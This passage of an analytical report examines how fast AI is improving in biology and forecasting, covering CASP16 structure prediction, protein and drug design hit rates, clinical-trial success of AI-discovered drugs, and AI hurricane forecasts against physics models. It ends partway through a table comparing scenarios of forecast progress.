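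Antibodies bound to their targets are among the hardest complexes to predict because they lack the shared evolutionary history that leaves traces in the sequences of most proteins that fit together. CASP16 had eight of these complexes, and the best group did well on five. It relied mainly on traditional docking rather than AlphaFold. In docking, a program tries many ways of fitting two shapes together. With only eight complexes, one more success would change the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

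Newer models may have improved on this. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that NovaAtom-Lite, which Geodesic Intelligence announced in November 2026, succeeded on 79 per cent of antibody–target tests, compared with 47 per cent for AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 model. Geodesic ran the comparison itself, so it is weaker evidence than a blind round. It also gives only two data points, from different developers.

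Prediction of the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, has shown no sudden improvement. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets, and the predictions were no better than in 2022. Almost all were poor unless researchers already knew the structure of a similar molecule, and deep learning did not beat older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training examples. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, released only 116 new RNA-only structures in 2024.

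CASP16 tested two abilities with small drug-like molecules. The first was predicting how a molecule sits in its protein. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 unpublished structures, 189 of them for a single protein. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every participating group, with a typical error of just over 1 ångström. Specialists in computation usually count anything within 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a chemist deciding which molecule to make next would want 1 ångström. About half of the predictions met that stricter standard.

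The second ability was predicting how tightly a molecule binds, and everyone did badly at it. The best correlation with the measured order (Kendall's τ) was 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. At that level, the best method would rank two randomly chosen molecules correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Giving participants the true structures did not help. A later model, Boltz-2, outperformed all the original entries on the same 140 protein–molecule pairs, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026). However, the pairs involve only two target proteins, and Boltz-2's developers ran the test after the competition. There have been too few comparable rounds to estimate a growth rate for either ability.

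New data may cause the next jump. A group of drug companies trained the open-source model OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and the resulting model clearly outperformed those trained on public data, IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد* reports. Within five years, the British project OpenBind aims to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. If progress depends on releases like these, it is likely to come in steps, at different times for different kinds of molecule.

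### How many designed molecules bind

Designing a new molecule that works is a different task from predicting the shape of a known one. Laboratories measure success at design by the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind to their target.

In 2025 the American company Chai Discovery published *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, on its model Chai-2. The company chose 52 targets for which the Protein Data Bank held no known antibody. Chai-2 designed up to 20 antibodies or nanobodies (smaller relatives of antibodies) for each, and the company tested them in the laboratory. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one such hit. The company says this hit rate is more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods, though it did not run those methods on the same 52 targets.

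Chai-2's hit rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. If every design had the same 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs would give at least one hit for 97 per cent of targets (1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97). Chai-2 had hits for only 50 per cent, so its successes must have clustered on the easier targets. A team that happened to choose only such targets could report a hit rate of around 30 per cent with the same model.

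General-purpose language models have since started to do similar work. In November 2026 OpenAI said about 11 per cent of the proteins designed by its GPT-6.2 models bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. The five targets included proteins linked to cancer and immune disease. The language model designed the three-dimensional structures, and a specialised AI tool then worked out amino acid sequences that would fold into them. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, called the work a proof of principle and said key stages still need specialised systems.

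The targets, the kinds of protein and the type of AI all differ between the 2025 and 2026 results, so the drop in hit rate from 16 to 11 per cent is not evidence of a decline. It is a notable gain in breadth that a language model can design working proteins at all, and a chart of hit rates would not show it.

Small molecules have their own blind contest, CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-Finding Experiments). In its first challenge, with results published in 2024, 23 teams each chose up to 100 purchasable molecules they expected to bind to part of LRRK2, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease. No molecule was known to bind to that part. Some teams used AI and others used older methods. An independent laboratory tested 1,955 of the choices, and 73 of them, or 3.7 per cent, appeared to bind at least weakly. After a second round with related molecules and a second type of test,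 only seven families of molecules still appeared to bind.

The CACHE challenges are the better model for measuring progress, because every team in a challenge faces the same target and one laboratory does all the testing. But each challenge uses a new target, so a higher hit rate could mean better methods or an easier protein. To estimate a growth rate for antibody or small-molecule design, someone would have to test each year's best model on the same set of targets and keep the results secret so that later models could not learn from them.

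### Do the models generalise?

A model can score well on new problems because it has learned how molecules behave, or because the problems closely resemble its training examples. Drug designers need a model that has learned how molecules behave, since the most valuable targets are often ones nobody has managed to drug.

Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all published after the training cut-off date for AlphaFold 3 and similar models. They sorted the structures by how closely they resembled earlier ones. The models did well on complexes that resembled their training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in proteins. CASP16's good results for small molecules also call for caution, because the Protein Data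 Bank already held related structures for many of them.

Language models have a similar weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could predict protein structures on their own. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Some scientists also suspect that OpenAI's protein designs partly reproduce training data. But Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did.

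Sometimes the problem is a weak baseline. Many groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells to predict what happens when a gene is switched on or off, which would help with choosing drug targets. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models against deliberately simple methods in *Nature Methods*, and none of the models did better. One of the simple methods predicted the effect of changing two genes at once by adding together the effects of changing each alone.

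If the study had compared the seven models only with one another, it could have shown newer ones beating older ones, which would have looked like progress. The study covers one point in time, so it cannot show how fast such models are improving, and later models may have outperformed the simple methods.

### Stanford's virtual biotech

In September 2026 a Stanford team described in *Science* a "virtual biotech", a group of AI agents organised like a drug company. Business Today reports that the agents catalogued roughly 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, which the researchers say could take human teams years. In these records, drugs did better when their target was concentrated in particular cell types and when its gene behaved like an on-off switch. Such drugs were 40 per cent more likely to move from the first phase of human trials to the second, and 48 per cent more likely to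 reach the market.

The agents then proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that finds cells carrying the protein B7-H3 and delivers a toxic drug to them. They used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave breakthrough status, which speeds up the development of promising drugs, to an established drug company's treatment based on the same idea. The Stanford team calls this independent validation.

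This match is weaker evidence than it seems. Drug development takes years, so a treatment that impressed regulators in August 2025 must have appeared in the literature well before January. The description appears to fit ifinatamab deruxtecan, a B7-H3 drug from Daiichi Sankyo and Merck that had already been in human trials for several years. The agents may have reasoned their way to a good idea, but they could also have picked up one that researchers already considered promising.

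Reporting a retrospective match also leaves out any other proposals that did not resemble a later success. With 50,000 trials and many possible features of a target, some features in the trial data will correlate with success by chance, and only trials that the agents have not seen can show which correlations hold. Niazi warns more generally that good results on past data do not reliably predict prospective performance in drug discovery, and that researchers markedly under-report prospective failures.

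The Stanford researchers plan to use real laboratories to test other targets that the system has identified. The experiment would be most informative if they fixed the full list of targets in advance, tested all of them alongside targets chosen by human experts, and published every result. Measuring a growth rate would require repeating the same experiment with later systems.

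## Clinical trials of AI-designed drugs

A molecule that binds its target well in the laboratory can still poison people, break down before it reaches the right tissue, or act on a protein that has little to do with the disease. Drug companies discover these problems in clinical trials, which have three phases. The figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

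| Phase | People | What it tests | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70 per cent |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33 per cent |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe at scale | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 per cent |

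Multiplying the three rates shows that a drug entering phase I has about a 6 per cent chance of passing all three phases. Regulators approve around 12 per cent of candidates, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026. The industry averages used as a baseline for AI-designed drugs can therefore differ by a factor of two.

### The first count of trial results

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the first count of clinical trial results for AI-discovered drugs across many companies. Twenty-four of these drugs had finished phase I by December 2023, and 21 had succeeded. Ten had finished phase II, and four had succeeded. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* compares these results with historical success rates of roughly 40 to 65 per cent in phase I and 30 to 40 per cent in phase II.

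With so few drugs, luck matters a lot. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. If a share p of n drugs succeeded, Wilson's formula for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 69 to 96 per cent in Phase I, where 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded, and about 17 to 69 per cent in Phase II, where 4 of 10 did.

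The phase I interval lies entirely above the historical range, so the advantage is probably not due to chance alone. It is less impressive compared with the FDA's figure of 70 per cent. If AI-discovered drugs passed phase I at that rate, 21 or more would still pass in about 4 per cent of samples of 24 drugs.

The phase II interval is so wide that AI-discovered drugs could be succeeding half as often as other drugs or nearly twice as often. Ten trials can't establish that their success rate equals the industry average, though many writers describe it that way. At a success rate of 40 per cent, narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 90 completed trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compared the same 40 per cent with a current industry average of 29 per cent, which makes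 AI-discovered drugs look better than average. PitchBook's 40 per cent also rests on only ten trials.

Newer counts have not narrowed the range much. IQVIA (2026), which supplies data to the drug industry, checked a set of programmes for real AI involvement and found that they succeeded in phase II about as often as comparable programmes without AI. Too few had been through phase III to analyse. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), though a drug can complete a phase without passing it. Jayatunga and colleagues counted ten phase II completions two years earlier, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

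Niazi adds that many of the outcomes in Jayatunga's count came from company announcements rather than independent registries. Business decisions, such as stopping a trial to save money, also caused many of the phase I failures and several of the phase II ones, so the pass rates depend partly on how much money the companies had.

### Better molecules or better knowledge of disease

Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs it, how long it lasts and whether it does harm at useful doses. Chemists have data on these properties for many earlier molecules, and AI can learn from this data. Phase II also tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients with the disease. A well-made molecule can therefore pass phase I but fail phase II because it targets the wrong protein.

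Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, interpret the combination of high phase I and ordinary phase II success to mean that AI has improved the molecules without improving knowledge of disease. This fits the numbers, but it is still a guess because there are only ten phase II results.

The choice of targets, rather than better molecules, could explain the phase I result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) discusses an objection from the drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender, that AI companies tended to choose targets with well-established biology. If earlier drugs have acted safely on a protein, a new drug for the same protein is likely to pass phase I however it was designed. But a well-understood target should also help in phase II, so if Bender is right, an average phase II result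 is slightly disappointing.

The mix of diseases, by contrast, puts the AI-discovered molecules at a disadvantage, because about half of those in phases I and II were for cancer, where drugs fail more often. Singhera and colleagues report failure rates for 2017 to 2025 that imply 35 per cent of cancer drugs passed phase I and 21 per cent passed phase II. Four successes out of ten is better than 21 per cent, but ten ordinary cancer drugs would produce four or more successes about 14 per cent of the time. A fair comparison would match each AI-designed drug with a conventional one for the same disease and a similarly well-known target.

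### Drugs whose targets AI chose

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule, so the drug's trials test both. Rentosertib targets TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually replaces working lung. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico then ran a phase IIa trial (a small, early phase II trial) in 71 patients in China, randomly assigned to four roughly equal groups. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, three groups took different doses and the fourth took a placebo for 12 weeks, while all continued their usual medicines.

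The trial mainly tested safety, but the drug became famous for its result on a secondary measure, lung function. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

Those averages are imprecise because each group had about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs gives a 95 per cent interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the top-dose group. If the placebo average was about as uncertain, the interval for the difference between the groups would run from roughly zero to 240 millilitres. In the top-dose group, 67 per cent of patients finished the treatment, compared with 88 per cent on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease.

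The first patient in the phase III trial of rentosertib received a dose in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029.

Two other drugs with AI-chosen targets have failed. BenevolentAI tested BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema, in 91 adults. It was safe but missed its goals for itch and inflammation. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a candidate Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. One encouraging result and two failures are roughly what the usual phase II odds would produce, though three drugs are far too few to estimate a rate.

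### REC-994 and DSP-1181

Recursion Pharmaceuticals tested REC-994 in a phase II trial for cerebral cavernous malformation, a rare disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In early results, lesions shrank in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose and 28 per cent on placebo. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, according to 360info, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. A count of successes made between those two announcements could reasonably have included REC-994. Rentosertib's lung measurements cover only 12 weeks, which is one reason its year-long phase III trial matters.

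DSP-1181 is usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma developed it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They finished the exploratory research, which usually takes about four and a half years, in under 12 months. Sumitomo abandoned the drug after phase I because it had not met the study's criteria. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, notes that its safety profile was favourable and concludes that faster discovery does not guarantee clinical success. Exscientia's chief executive said his company had only designed the molecule and Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions.

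### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, which Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two phase III trials, one with 1,108 participants, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that zasocitinib also beat apremilast, an older pill, and met all 44 ranked secondary goals. More than 90 per cent of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026). In June, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu, 2026) reported that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, in a separate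 phase III trial.

These are strong results from large trials, and the FDA should decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027. AI's contribution is less clear. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound Nimbus identified in 2020. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that human genetics had pointed to TYK2 and that machine learning helped to "polish" the molecule. Zasocitinib is therefore a good example of computation producing a better molecule for a known target, but its approval would be little evidence of whether AI can find new targets.

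"AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. In Human Progress' *How AI Uncovers New Ways to Tackle Difficult Diseases*, Professor Charlotte Deane says that every example so far has also involved a lot of human work. The FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI. In November 2026 AIAIAI.FYI counted no approved drugs that AI had discovered or designed. By early 2027 the same set of approved drugs could give a count of one or zero, depending on how people classify zasocitinib. A looser definition would already include baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that BenevolentAI's software helped to repurpose for Covid-19.

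### Growth in candidates and investment

Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, with growth of more than 60 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Singhera and colleagues note that 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023. The industry tracker Medspark, which IntuitionLabs quotes, gives about two dozen for late 2023 and more than 173 for early 2026. Combining these counts in different ways gives very different growth rates.

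| Earlier count | Later count | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 24 in trials, late 2023 (Medspark) | 173 in trials, early 2026 (Medspark) | 7.2-fold | About 9 months |
| 67 in trials, 2023 (Jayatunga) | 173 in trials, early 2026 (Medspark) | 2.6-fold | About 19 months |
| 75 ever entered, end of 2023 (Jayatunga) | 117 ever entered, December 2025 (Haque and Sai-Palm) | 1.6-fold | About 3 years |

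Medspark's low starting figure is hard to reconcile with the 67 molecules that Jayatunga's team found in trials at about the same time, so the nine-month doubling is probably an artifact. Relabelling could inflate any of these rates, because as AI tools become standard in chemistry, more companies can truthfully call a drug AI-enabled even if their work has changed little.

According to the consultancy McKinsey, investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion. A few large deals make up much of such totals. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a single $2.1 billion round for Isomorphic Labs made up 87 per cent of the field's disclosed venture capital in the first half of 2026, when the company had not yet named a drug candidate. The headline values of partnerships can also overstate the money committed. Singh (2026) found in *AI in drug discovery* that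 several 2025 deals with headline values above $5 billion paid only 2 per cent up front, with the rest depending on later success.

The number of drug candidates and the amount of investment both measure effort, and either can double without the AI improving. Their growth has also not visibly increased the total number of drugs in development. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports an estimate by the data firm Citeline that this total has been fairly flat for several years. AI programmes are still a small part of it, so they could be growing without visibly changing the total.

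### Speed, approval rates and Eroom's law

AI has sped up the early work. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by Insilico's researchers, reports that the company now takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate for trials, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico's chief executive has used 4.5 years as the comparison. Depending on the baseline, the speed-up is between about twofold and fourfold, though no independent study across companies has confirmed it. These figures compare Insilico's average only with an industry baseline, so they don't show how fast the process is improving over time.

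However, the 12 per cent approval rate in the Reuters report has changed little in decades. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI in Drug Discovery* that AI-assisted drugs have an 8 to 12 per cent chance of approval, the same as for the rest of the industry. They also found that biological complexity, safety problems and weak efficacy still cause most late-stage failures.

Jayatunga's counts give success rates of 87.5 per cent in phase I and 40 per cent in phase II. If these early rates held up, 35 per cent of drugs would reach phase III, about twice the historical share. Research productivity would then roughly double, assuming success rates in phase III matched the historical average. Nearly all of that gain would come from phase I, and it would be a one-time increase unless the rates continued to rise.

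Doubling the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending would reverse about nine years of Eroom's law, the observation that this number halves roughly every nine years. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law of exponential growth in computer chips. Both trends held for decades, so drug output per dollar fell by about 7 per cent a year even as researchers' computers improved exponentially.

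The decline levelled off after about 2010, well before AI-designed drugs reached trials, so AI cannot be the cause. Khairil and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reversed the rise in development costs and timelines. Approvals of new cancer drugs, one part of the output, have not surged either. Singhera and colleagues count 11 to 19 a year between 2018 and 2023, and 16 in 2025.

However, it is too early to learn much about recent AI from drug approvals. Singhera and colleagues put the average time from choosing a cancer drug's target to its approval at about 14 years, of which trials take 10.8. If AI cut everything before the trials to a single day, the whole process would be only about a quarter shorter, because patients would still have to enrol, take the drug and wait for its effects.

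Trial results therefore reflect the AI of several years ago. Rentosertib entered phase I in 2021, according to Mao and Yan, and its phase III results are due in 2029. If design systems had become ten times better since 2023, no completed phase III trial would show it yet, so the absence of approvals is poor evidence that progress is slow. Phase III results will be too few to show exponential progress in medicines themselves, rather than in the tools for designing them, until well into the 2030s.

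### AI-simulated trials

Reliable simulations could shorten the delay, since some take a month or less. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates how virtual patients would respond to a drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials before the results were out, and by October it had been right about five of six.

The simulation correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, failure for a muscular dystrophy drug and a heart drug, and a weak benefit for a second heart drug. It wrongly predicted success for Novartis' pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood but did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. Bragi Lovetrue, co-founder of the company behind the simulation, said it had missed inherited differences in the particle's size.

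Sharing the forecasts in advance makes this better evidence than a match with past results, but six trials are very few. BioinvestGPT got five of the six right, and coin flips would do at least as well 11 per cent of the time (7 in 64). Predicting failure for every drug would have got four right, if the weak benefit counts as a failure.

BioinvestGPT has also predicted that four trials with results due by the end of 2026 will fail. Two are phase III trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab, and two are phase II trials of zasocitinib for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Biogen's Diana Gallagher objects that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so software that learns from past trials may be prone to predict another failure. If all four predictions are correct, BioinvestGPT will have been right nine times out of ten, and guessing by coin flip would do that well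 only about 1 per cent of the time. But someone who always predicted failure would have been right eight times, so BioinvestGPT's predictions of success are a better test of its simulations.

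## AI in the simulation of weather, fluids and molecules

Weather is the best place to measure how fast AI is improving at simulation, because forecasters can check a forecast within days and do so thousands of times a year. Clinical trial results, by contrast, reflect the AI of several years earlier. AI can reduce the computing needed to produce a forecast and can also make the forecast more accurate. The reduction in computing has been very large, but most of it happened in a single step.

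### Solving equations and learning shortcuts

A physics simulation divides the air, water or metal under study into cells and stores a few numbers for each cell. It then uses physical equations to calculate how those numbers change over a short time step, and repeats this until it reaches the desired date. For heat spreading along a metal rod, each step is

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + k · (Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁)

where Tᵢ is the temperature of cell i and k depends on the material, the size of the cells and the length of the step. If a cell at 20 degrees lies between two cells at 10 degrees and k is 0.1, it cools to 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 40 + 10) = 18 degrees. A weather model does the same for wind, pressure, temperature and humidity, with much more complicated equations. Smaller cells usually give better results, but halving their width in all three dimensions means eight times as many cells. The time steps usually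 have to be half as long too, so the work grows 16-fold.

A learned emulator replaces this calculation with a neural network trained on many past or simulated states to predict a later state directly from an earlier one. Google DeepMind's storm model, WeatherNext Cyclones, moves forward six hours at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that such a forecast takes less than a minute on a single chip. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that the model is about ten times as fast as GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, and orders of magnitude faster than conventional models.

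Further gains in speed matter less. The model's forecasts arrive about six and a half hours after the time they start from because it needs an estimate of the current weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), so cutting the calculation from a minute to a second would hardly change the delay. Forecasts that take little computing are still useful because forecasters can run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start or develop slightly differently, to see how likely each outcome is. WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 scenarios for a storm instead of the usual 50. Alet and colleagues calculated that, for users whose precautions cost a thousandth of the possible loss, its forecasts of hurricane-force winds were worth more with 1,000 scenarios seven days ahead than with 50 scenarios five days ahead.

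Weather emulators also depend on the physics models they compete with. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps in the record, which forecasting centres fill using a physics model. DeepMind trained its storm model on about 20 terabytes of these reconstructions. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) makes the same point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A few newer AI models start directly from observations, but most still need a physics-based estimate of current weather to produce a forecast.

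### The old pace of one day per decade

Conventional forecasts have gained about one day of useful range every ten years. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet illustrate this in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) with ECMWF scores that compare predicted and actual pressure patterns about five and a half kilometres up. By this measure, a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Better observations, better methods and faster computers all contributed.

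Whether this progress counts as exponential depends on the unit. Weather is chaotic, so small errors at the start of a forecast grow. If they double every D days, a starting error e₀ becomes e₀ · 2^(t/D) after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit E, which happens at

t = D · log₂(E / e₀)

If a forecast's error doubles every D days, halving the starting error extends the forecast's useful range by D days. The useful range therefore grows only linearly even when the starting error shrinks exponentially. This doubling is a fair approximation of how real forecast errors grow. In the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts for 2020 to 2024, the average error in a storm's position slightly more than doubled between day two and day four, from 109 to 238 kilometres.

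Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that NHC's Atlantic position errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent over the past couple of decades. The errors have therefore halved roughly once per decade, which is slow exponential progress. Nearly all of it came before NHC began using the new AI models in 2025. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that NHC set accuracy records at every forecast length in the 2024 Atlantic season. Progress was less steady in the eastern Pacific, where the five-year average error had levelled off.

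### From GraphCast to WeatherNext Cyclones

In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, an AI model that made a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat ECMWF's main physics model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, tested another AI model, Pangu-Weather, on 88 storms from 2018. Its three-day forecasts misplaced the storms by an average of 120 kilometres, compared with 162 for ECMWF's physics model. ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into daily operation alongside the physics model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

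These models predicted where a storm would go well but its strength poorly. ECMWF found in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* that a model trained like AIFS made storms far too weak, partly because it was trained on several forecast steps in a row. Leaving out that training preserved most of the track accuracy and brought the predicted strength close to the physics model's.

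ECMWF has since tried a simpler repair. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second machine-learning system that learns the errors AIFS tends to make and corrects them. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that this cut the error in forecasts of storm strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. That is impressive for one added component, but adding another would probably not cut the error threefold again.

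DeepMind addressed the same weakness during training by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms, only about 10 megabytes, to the 20 terabytes of global weather data. The resulting model's three-day forecasts of maximum wind speed had an error 3.75 knots smaller than those of HAFS, a detailed American physics model built for hurricanes. Alet and colleagues equate that improvement with ten years of earlier progress.

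For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average error in track forecasts five days ahead was 370 kilometres for ECMWF's physics ensemble, 335 for GenCast and 230 for WeatherNext Cyclones. The physics ensemble's error reached 230 kilometres at about 3.75 days, so WeatherNext Cyclones gave just over 30 hours of extra warning at that level of accuracy. Its advantage across forecast lengths was typically a day or more, which is why its three-day forecasts are often described as being as good as earlier two-day ones.

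Storm forecast errors are comparable only when the models are tested on the same storms. DeepMind's average three-day error in the 2025 Atlantic season was 123 kilometres, while Pangu-Weather's was 120 for the storms of 2018. These two figures do not show that AI storm forecasting has failed to improve, because the storms, the regions and the rules of the comparison were all different.

### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

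After the season, NHC checks every forecast against its best reconstruction of each storm. The table gives average position errors for 2025 in kilometres, converted from the nautical miles in Cangialosi and colleagues' report. All forecasters in a given column predicted the same cases.

| Forecaster | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 2 days | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
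|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 77 | 123 | 321 | 72 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast | 91 | 151 | 312 | 76 | 97 | 207 |
| ECMWF physics model | 121 | 190 | 323 | 100 | 131 | 252 |
| US global physics model (GFS) | 146 | 238 | 671 | 101 | 145 | 295 |
| Number of forecasts | 135 | 103 | 59 | 116 | 87 | 49 |

The claim about three-day and two-day forecasts holds up well against ECMWF's physics model in the Atlantic, where DeepMind's error at three days (123 kilometres) was almost the same as ECMWF's at two (121 kilometres). But the gain depends on which forecast DeepMind's is compared with. Interpolation between the forecast lengths in the report puts DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecast about 34 hours ahead of GFS, 23 hours ahead of ECMWF and only 9 hours ahead of NHC's human forecasters, who combine many models.

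DeepMind's lead over NHC and ECMWF had also disappeared by day five in the Atlantic. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, October 2025) reported preliminary figures in which DeepMind's five-day error was less than half that of GFS. The final figures confirm this, but GFS had an unusually bad season. ECMWF's five-day error was within 1 per cent of DeepMind's.

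DeepMind was less dominant in forecasting storm strength. Its three-day wind-speed error in the Atlantic was 14.6 knots, the same as NHC's. In the eastern Pacific its error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for NHC, and one of the American hurricane models also beat it there.

Only preliminary results are available for 2026. Lowry reports that through 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better than NHC's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as NHC's.

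Much of the apparent rapid growth in DeepMind's lead over NHC at five days may come from where the storms formed. In the 2025 table, DeepMind was 22 per cent better than NHC in the eastern Pacific and 3 per cent worse in the Atlantic, which gives a lead of about 6 per cent when the two regions are pooled. According to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), the 2026 season brought record activity in the Pacific and little in the Atlantic. If DeepMind had performed exactly as in 2025, a season with only eastern Pacific storms would have raised its lead from 6 to 22 per cent.

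NHC's forecasts are also becoming a less useful baseline. Its forecasters consulted AI models during the 2025 season, and in 2026 NHC added DeepMind's model to some of the averages that guide its official forecasts. A better AI model now improves the human forecasts too, so the AI's lead could shrink while both get more accurate.

### One jump or a steeper trend

At the old pace, forecasts gained a tenth of a day, or about 2.4 hours, per year, so gaining a full day at once equals ten years of progress. But if forecasts then gain 2.4 hours in every later year, they are improving at the old rate again, only from a higher starting point.

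The table compares the old trend with three possible futures after AI arrives. In two of them, forecasts gain one day immediately, then either keep improving at the old pace or stop improving. In the third, they gain half a day every year.

| Days gained after | Old trend | One jump, then old pace | One jump, then no progress | Half a day every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
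| 2 years | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
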